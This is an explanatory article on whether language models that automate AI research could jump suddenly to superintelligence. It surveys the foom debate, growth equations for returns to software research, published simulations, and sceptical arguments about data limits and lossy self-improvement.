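# Could language models that improve themselves jump suddenly to superintelligence?

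## What foom means, and how a language model could improve itself

Foom is an informal name for a jump from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, in which AI itself does the work of improving AI. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The idea is much older than the language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents, and the people who first developed it were thinking of other machines. Language models now help to build their own successors, so whether the old argument applies to them has become a practical question.

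The British mathematician I. J. Good gave that argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

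Good's argument needs the process to repeat, with the first AI building a second and the second building a third. Good leaves this step implicit, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, spells it out. The argument also doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each one takes to build, so an explosion in Good's sense could last a weekend or a century.

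The time limit came later, in a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades, and by "local" he meant that the increase would happen in one AI or project rather than across the whole economy. "Foom" meant an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly deliver technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule).

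Yudkowsky remarked that most critics attack the word "fast", but Hanson attacked "local". He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later and never became dominant. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The two disputes are separate, because progress could be very fast in several laboratories at once.

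Usage has since loosened. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, allows "minutes, days, or months", but not years. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its date. A slow climb might already have begun, while a sudden jump might be forty years away.

### Faster, accelerating, sudden

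People often confuse three claims about AI progress. The mildest is that it has become faster. If AI tools let a laboratory do in six months what used to take a year, and the tools don't improve further, progress doubles in speed and stays at that rate. Yudkowsky's example of a one-off gain is a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A compiler that optimises its own code might then run 50 per cent faster, but it can do this only once.

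Progress accelerates when its pace keeps rising. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the $10 of interest each year has received a total of $10, then $20, then $30, while someone who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. But feedback can be too weak to build on itself. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the time of GPT-4, gives the example of a factory that costs $10 million a year to run and spends $5 million on research to make itself 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over sixteen years to pay for itself.

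Acceleration comes in several strengths. Let *A* stand for the level of AI capability and d*A*/d*t* for the rate at which it rises. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes three cases:

- d*A*/d*t* = *A* gives ordinary exponential growth.
- d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* grows faster than any exponential, yet never becomes infinite at a finite date.
- d*A*/d*t* = *A*² does become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

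If each curve starts at a level of 2 and time is measured in years, the first reaches about 40 after three years and the second about 1.1 million, while the third reaches infinity after only six months. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. The essay treats it as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before then.

Whether a jump is sudden depends on how long it takes, which the shape of the growth curve alone does not determine. Exponential growth that doubled capability every week would multiply it about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and would count as foom. A curve that reached infinity in 2090 could still rise slowly for decades. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued that a self-improving system should either peter out or explode, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce an outcome in between. One reader replied "Why not estimate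 m?", where *m* is the growth constant in Yudkowsky's equation. Without a value for *m*, the equation fits a one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff equally well.

### From raw text to working agent

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every word or word-fragment that could come next. Pretraining sets the weights. A program goes through trillions of fragments from web pages, books and code, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions or finish tasks.

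Developers track this stage with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts text from outside its training data. A model that always gave the correct next fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. A lower loss means better predictions, but it does not by itself show that the model can do any particular job.

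The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts at tasks. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, and a program checks each result, for example by verifying a proof or running tests on code. The training program then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, were the first public products of this approach. They were called reasoning models because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers also train models on human examples and human ratings, which probably matter more for how a model behaves toward users than for its mathematical ability.

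Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and each piece of output takes computing power, or compute. A developer can use more compute on a hard problem by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies in parallel.

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It is surrounded by ordinary software called a scaffold, which passes the model's output to other programs, feeds back the results, stores notes and starts more copies of the model to work on parts of a job. A model and scaffold that work through many steps towards a goal are together called an agent.

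A model can help its successor at each of these points. For pretraining, it can filter the data or write new data, propose changes to the network's design, and write code that uses the chips more efficiently. For reinforcement learning, it can write new tasks and the programs that check the answers. It can reduce the computation inference needs, which frees chips for research. It can also rewrite the scaffold, which is the quickest change because a new scaffold needs no training run and can be in use the same afternoon. Some of this predates today's models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions AI that found better training algorithms in 2016 and, in 2022, a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that makes up most of a training run.

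This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and for building a new system as well as altering an old one. That broad sense suits language models better than the example Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which an AI devises a better algorithm for storing its memories and writes it directly into its own source code. A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, which nobody wrote and nobody can edit line by line, so larger improvements generally require more training.

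### Efficiency, speed and capability

People who agree that AI will improve AI may have different kinds of improvement in mind. One kind is an efficiency gain, which means getting the same performance from less compute. If last year's model took 6,000 chips to train, and a new method reaches the same scores in the same time with 1,000, training efficiency has risen sixfold. Several recent mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track only efficiency gains, which are easier to measure than intelligence. In those models, the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency on a fixed stock of chips doubles the workforce without making any worker smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore prefers to call the result "a labour explosion".

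A speed gain means doing the same work in less time. For example, an agent might write a program in one hour that used to take it eight. Running more copies of the agent does not always speed up the work, because some tasks consist of steps that must be done in order. *Hard Takeoff* emphasized speed because a chip at the time ran at two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second.

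A capability gain is success at tasks that earlier systems could not do at all, no matter how many copies ran or for how long. An example is a proof that no number of older models would ever have found. Yudkowsky illustrates this by noting that a human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can.

Capability is the hardest of these to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score per model by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the top score rose linearly from September 2024 into the summer of 2026, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On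 this scale, progress was faster but not accelerating, although a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research.

### Where things stand

As of December 2026, models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research, but people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as days of research output. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run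 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing at three-quarters of the complex coding jobs on inference software. Researchers at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

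People disagree about whether this loop could produce a sudden jump if the AI in it is a language model. Some argue that it could, because once AI does most of the research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. Progress would then explode unless new ideas became harder to find faster than the research effort grew. Others think language models are badly suited to a jump because they improve bit by bit, through long and expensive training runs. Still others think a jump may well come, but from a different kind of AI that can learn or reason in some way language models can't.

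## The view that automated AI research could set off an explosion

The modern argument for an explosion concerns how fast an AI company would make progress if its research staff were all AI systems. It doesn't require a machine that rewrites its own source code. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked the argument out in detail in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The most prominent recent version is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that the evidence for it is preliminary.

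Both papers focus on a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from better algorithms alone, with the number of chips fixed. A new chip factory takes years to build, while a better algorithm can be used in further research immediately. If software improvements alone can keep speeding up research, slow chip production won't prevent an explosion. Holding the number of chips fixed is also a cautious assumption, since companies would keep buying more.

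### From one automated researcher to millions

The argument starts with a system that nobody has built: an AI that can do every task in AI research, from choosing the questions to running the experiments and training the next model. Forethought calls this ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation".

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model has enough chips to run a great many copies. In early 2025 Forethought estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues started instead from the roughly ten trillion tokens (words or word-fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced about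 that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. This makes OpenAI's daily output equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ, though they allow that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. This may be wrong, because recent models do better when they reason for longer, and the first ones to match experts may need to reason for a very long time. Forethought considers an AI that must think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought replies that the computing power needed to run AI falls quickly. It estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months,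 though at that rate a thousandfold improvement would still take five years.

A thousand times as many researchers should speed up progress, but by less than a thousand times, because they would duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments. To show that the size of the workforce matters, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, a company with a tenth of its present researchers, where progress would probably slow dramatically. Forethought guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to roughly one or two.

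### The condition for acceleration

By itself, this is only a one-off increase in speed. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

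Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers rather than six, and that each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two AIs finish three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. Progress accelerates whenever the next doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce.

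The general version uses an equation that economists developed for the growth of technology. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures losses from working in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

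Once AI does all the research, labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, or *L* = *C* · *A*. Substituting this into the equation, and combining the fixed quantities into a single constant *k*, gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of *k* · *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is called the returns to software research. When cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Human research also has a value of *r*, so researchers can estimate it from past progress without waiting for full automation.

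*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The two definitions give different numbers, but both cross 1 when λ equals β. The published estimates are of the ratio λ/β.

The equation also shows how long an explosion would take. Each doubling of *A* lasts 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1, three values of β give the following times for ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold gain:

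| | β = 0.8 (*r* = 1.25) | β = 1 (*r* = 1) | β = 1.25 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 19% longer |
| Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | 5.8 | 10 | 24.6 |
| Total if the first takes six months | 2.9 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |
| Total if the first takes one month | 5.8 months | 10 months | 2 years |

If the first doubling takes six months, even the accelerating case takes almost three years. The decelerating case takes less time than that if its first doubling takes only a month. A value of *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for a sudden jump, and progress can be very fast for a period without it.

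Forethought gives two more extreme cases, both starting with a doubling in one month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about thirty times better in ten months. If *r* is 3, the following doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on. The first ten doublings would then take less than twelve weeks in total, which would be a sudden jump.

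Two processes with the same *r* can also accelerate at very different rates, because the exponent in the growth rate is the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. In one example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *r* is about 1.4 and the exponent is 0.39. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

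But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work would make it less than twice as fast. If λ is 1, with the same *r* and the same first doubling, the tenfold increase in pace takes 23 months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses an effective λ of only 0.3 to allow for duplication and for limited compute to run experiments, and at that value the increase takes six years. The 17-month estimate also assumes that full automation brings no initial jump in speed, so it could be too long as well as too short.

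### Estimates of r

Estimating *r* requires knowing how fast software improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a simple example. The useful work that AI does per unit of compute has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

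The two rates are so close that a small error in either could move *r* to the other side of 1, and the errors are not small. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency pools four estimates. Used alone, the highest would make *r* about 1.4 and the lowest about 0.1, but the lowest leaves out improvements that help mainly in larger training runs.

Forethought relied most on the estimate for computer vision, the field where Epoch AI had the best data. Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard. It has since made estimates for language models. The ranges in the table are 90 or 95 per cent intervals.

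| Field | Central *r* | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
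| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | | Forethought |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | | Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | | Forethought |

The main empirical support for the explosion view is that only chess has a central estimate below 1. But most of the intervals extend below 1, and some of the high figures are very rough. The estimate of 4 for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees. Forethought advises treating that estimate with particular caution.

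The estimates for AI also share several problems. Most of them track the cost of training a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running the model. They measure research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. They leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning and scaffolds, which biases them downwards. They also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips. In that case, *r* would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. For this reason, Forethought lowers its best-guess range from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

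A good estimate of *r* today wouldn't settle the matter either, because *r* must fall to zero as software nears the best that a given set of chips can do. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the growth rates expected in an explosion.

### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden asked how large an explosion would be and how long it would last. They simulated progress from the day a company fully automates its AI research, assuming that the company adds no chips and never pauses to check its work. Because the inputs are so uncertain, they ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

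| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effective λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine that the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but in their equation it makes progress only about 15 times faster. The larger number of workers contributes a factor of 2.8, and their faster thinking a factor of 5.5. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 when asked about the total, and 28 when asked about the possible sources one by one. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will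 already have made the easiest improvements by then.

Their value for *r* starts from the 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones. Improvements made after pretraining raise it to 4. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past gains came from trying out ideas on ever larger sets of chips. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the ideas that people and AI will have used up by 2030, which leaves 1.2. Each adjustment is a judgement, and several are large enough to change whether *r* implies an explosion or a fizzle.

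Estimates of how far software could improve before reaching its limits are even more speculative. By one estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^24 operations over about thirty years of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28 operations to train, ten thousand times as many. They then guess how far a learning system could improve on the brain, for instance by seeing more and better data. With wide margins for error, they estimate total gains of between 10^6 and 10^16 times. The effective compute behind leading models has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of progress.

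They report the following probabilities, to one significant figure:

| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years of AI progress | about 20% | about 10% |

Each "year" here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

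Much of the 60 per cent comes from the initial speed-up rather than the feedback loop. If software progress becomes eight times faster and stays there, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. At the median values, the loop adds little to this, since each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. To fit ten years of AI progress into one, software progress would have to average twenty times its recent pace for the whole year, which would require *r* to stay high and the limits to be far away.

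Whether any of this amounts to foom depends on how far away superintelligence is. Davidson and Houlden note that three years separated GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, from ChatGPT, and three more separated ChatGPT from o3, an early reasoning model. They estimate that an AI researcher far better than any human would be about six years of progress beyond the first fully automated one. Superintelligence in every intellectual field might take another four years of progress. On this very rough scale, foom needs about ten years of progress. The closest their results come to a probability of foom is a 20 per cent chance of that much progress within a year and a 10 per cent chance within four months, both assuming that full automation has already happened.

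The result depends on how the simulation begins. In another version, Davidson and Houlden have AI take over the research gradually, and they start from an earlier date with a higher *r* and more room for improvement. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32 per cent. Requiring a fresh training run for each new model barely changes the figures, because the company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training.

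These estimates fall well short of the original idea of foom. In 2013, Yudkowsky was still writing of an explosion that might last days or even seconds. Davidson and Houlden think progress over a year could average more than ten times its recent pace, but not thirty times unless a radically different approach to AI appears. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes roughly ten years of progress in thirteen months, and the project's model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of anything faster.

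Davidson and Houlden have since worked with two economists on a model that includes the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated full automation of software research combined with 5 per cent automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. The last part of such a curve is by far the steepest, so most of the change could come in a much shorter time.

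### More workers or better ones

The equation behind all these results describes what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls a labour explosion. A company with a billion automated researchers, each as good as the best human, would have enormous research power, but none of them would be superintelligent. The essay replies that the equation gives a lower bound. At any point the AI workforce could also research how to make AI more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines this with improving efficiency, so progress should be at least as fast as it would be from efficiency alone.

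This argument works only if extra copies are worth as much as the equation assumes. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is false, growth in the number of copies could overstate growth in useful research, and the equation would no longer give a lower bound. The objection is weaker if the AI that starts the loop matches the best people at every research task, and stronger if a company starts with a less capable AI and relies on running many copies of it.

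Tadepalli's alternative requires AI to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over new kinds of research task fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulated cases, but Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion because the data are too poor.

The same doubt about numbers can also count in favour of an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that if no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, then making each AI more capable is worth more than it is in the equation. Davidson and Houlden try to measure this effect. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They use 2, which is why their *r* doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. Without that step, and with every later adjustment kept in proportion, their median *r*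 would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the start. Their separate estimate for efficiency alone is an *r* between 1 and 2, but it doesn't include the deductions for a fixed stock of chips.

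## The view that language models are badly suited to a sudden jump

The growth equation behind the explosion argument does not account for where a large language model (LLM) would learn to do things no person can do. People wrote nearly all the text a model learns from in pretraining. Dearnaley (2023), in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, built a detailed sceptical argument on this. Other sceptics put less weight on data and more on the friction in any research organisation, or on the tendency of feedback loops to weaken.

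### Learning from human text

Roger Dearnaley treats a language model as a simulator of the people who wrote its training data. A bigger model simulates them more accurately, but even a perfect simulation of an average person gives average answers. Dearnaley imagines a model with enough computing power to simulate someone with an IQ of 1,000, using IQ as a loose stand-in for capability. Straight after pretraining, the model would never simulate such a person, because its training data contains nothing written by anyone with an IQ above even 200.

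A language model could still beat people in some ways. Groups of people write scientific papers and encyclopedia articles slowly, over many drafts, and a large enough model might produce text of that quality in one go. Dearnaley grants that this would be valuable and might help with the early stages of rapid self-improvement, but expects the gains to level off.

Developers could also push a model somewhat beyond the intelligence shown in its training data. It would have seen a little text by people with IQs up to about 160, and Dearnaley guesses that it could probably extrapolate to 180 and perhaps to 220, though he allows 240 for the sake of argument. Some effects of higher intelligence are easy to extrapolate, such as doing the same work faster and with fewer mistakes. It is much harder to predict which problems only a smarter mind could solve, or what such a mind would achieve after growing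 up among equals, with teachers and books at its own level. Dearnaley thinks these harder-to-predict effects matter most.

### The cost of a better corpus

Beyond that point Dearnaley sees only one reasonable way forward. The IQ-240 agents must write a new training corpus, at least as large as the internet text that the first model learned from, and developers must train a new model on it. If the new agents are *k* times as capable as the old ones, the cost works out as follows:

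- A model *k* times as capable needs at least *k* times as many weights, so each word takes about *k* times as much computing power to produce.
- Under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a 2022 result on the best way to spend a training budget, the amount of data should grow in proportion to the number of weights. The corpus must therefore be *k* times as long.
- Writing *k* times as many words at *k* times the cost per word multiplies the bill by *k*².

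Going from an IQ of 100 to 240 makes *k* equal to 2.4, so the new corpus would cost 2.4², or about 5.8, times as much as having IQ-100 agents write the first one. For developers the increase is even greater, because they got the first corpus almost free by collecting what people had already written. A second increase by the same factor would bring the cost to about 33 times that of the first corpus, and a third to about 190 times.

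Whether this slows progress depends on how much the available computing power grows from one generation to the next:

| Growth in computing power per generation | Time each generation takes | Shape of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times (*k*) | 2.4 times as long as the last | a straight line |
| 5.8 times (*k*²) | the same as the last | exponential |
| 13.8 times (*k*³) | less than half as long as the last | faster than exponential |

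Dearnaley's pessimistic result assumes that computing power grows only in proportion to *k*. He calls this assumption very arbitrary and admits to "cherry-picking the exponent" to get an interesting result. He expects computing power to grow much faster at first, in which case a computing requirement of *k*² would not stop progress from accelerating. The pessimistic result applies only once chips approach their physical limits and researchers have found the easy improvements to algorithms.

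Neither limit is close. The effective compute behind leading models (chips and algorithms combined) has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 5.8-fold increase takes about nine months.

Generating a second internet's worth of text has also become more practical. At OpenAI's daily output of roughly ten trillion tokens, a corpus of 30 trillion would take three days. Careful writing needs more computing power, and if a model reasoned through a hundred tokens for every one it kept, the job would take about ten months at the same rate. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a leading company. It is harder to tell whether the text would be good enough for a model to learn from.

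Other assumptions could raise or lower the compute required. Dearnaley suspects that the number of weights rises as *k*² rather than *k*. With the other steps unchanged, a single 2.4-fold improvement would then take 33 times as much compute. He also assumes that the agents need only think, but some of the new corpus would be scientific papers describing experiments that somebody has to carry out.

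The argument depends most on the assumption that smarter models will not need less data to learn. Dearnaley's reason is that pretraining does the learning, and its procedure stays the same however well the simulated agents reason. He extends a version of the argument to any kind of AI, because he thinks any mind needs a body of knowledge suited to its level. He estimates that a *k*-fold improvement in AI generally would take between *k*² and *k*³ times the resources.

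Dearnaley still expects that large numbers of agents somewhat smarter than any human would make science and the economy grow very fast. He doubts that AI would then jump suddenly to something far smarter, but he claims only to have lowered his own estimate of how likely that is.

### Training without superhuman text

Dearnaley gave the most important reply to his own argument in a postscript prompted by rumours about Q*, an OpenAI project. In mathematics, much of programming and simulated physical tasks, a program can check answers quickly. A model can then produce its own training data and keep only the answers that pass, so it might go far beyond human ability without any superhuman text to imitate. Dearnaley doubted that this would extend to all the scientific skills that foom requires. He thought there might be superb AI mathematicians long before AI was equally good at sciences where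 checking a result takes much longer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since made this the normal way to train reasoning models. A proof checker can verify a proof that neither it nor its programmers could have found, so a model can learn from solutions that no person wrote down. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Human text therefore no longer limits how capable models can become in fields with reliable checks, and the original argument holds only in other fields.

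Some readers of the post suggested that AI of roughly human ability could reach those other fields by building narrow superhuman systems, such as a theorem prover, and using their output to train a general model. Developers already do something similar. According to a review of recent training methods in the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 was trained this way. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, including one for science and mathematics, and then trained a single model on the specialists' written reasoning. This shows that a general model can absorb what specialists have learned, but it does not show that the general model is superhuman in subjects where no specialist had a good way to check its answers during training.

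Another reply was that people become experts after hearing and reading far fewer words than a language model needs. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, the estimate of a whole internet per generation would collapse. Dearnaley answers that evolution built a great deal into the brain, and that people also learn from sight, touch and their other senses. He accepts that a more efficient learner may be possible, but thinks that it would probably no longer be a language model. (Readers also argued that human-level AI could be transformative through speed alone, which is a separate matter.)

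With reinforcement learning, developers are now limited less by a shortage of text and more by a shortage of good tasks. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), an industry worth about $10 billion now builds practice environments for AI agents. For instance, a specialist in cross-border company buyouts might design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy thousands of these environments, and AI agents have begun to help make them. But unlike a proof checker, the specialist's criteria reward what the specialist already considers good work, so they might miss or even penalise something better.

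A newer form of the data argument starts from this shortage of tasks. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. Progress could therefore be rapid in mathematics and programming, and perhaps in AI research itself, without quickly producing superintelligence in every field. A company that automated its AI research would still have to deploy its AI widely and wait for the results.

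### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*, is less concerned with where the data would come from. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) accepts that models now help to improve models, but argues that too much gets lost along the way for this to explode. Lambert says that an explosion requires three things of the loop:

- It is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing further models.
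- It amplifies itself, so each generation brings bigger improvements than the last.
- It keeps running without losing efficiency, so friction does not flatten the curve early.

Lambert doubts that the loop amplifies itself, because the research that AI can automate is too narrow. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularised a tool called autoresearch, which lets agents run experiments to lower a model's loss. Agents do well when there is one number to improve. But a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model, and a model that gets better at some tasks does not necessarily get better at designing its successor. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, there was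 similar excitement about AutoML, the automated search for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

A recent test suggests that agents are still far from mastering even the narrow tasks. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data or designing a network. Each task starts from a working baseline, and the agent's score is the percentage of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 per cent, and no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on the pretraining tasks. The scale is harsh because a perfect result can mean zero loss, which is impossible on ordinary text. But every task has a single score to improve, and Lambert expected agents to be good at this kind of work.

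Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from a common observation among researchers, including Lambert, that agents contribute to leading research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that picks every apple within its reach gives one very good harvest, but the gains continue only if each new robot can reach higher than the last.

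Readers of Lambert's essay on *Interconnects* asked whether people could eventually turn most AI research into tasks that are easy to check, where large numbers of agents already do well. Someone in the same discussion called models "quite awful" at creating their own training data, though good at getting the most out of existing data. If that weakness lasts, models will be unable to do a large part of the research themselves.

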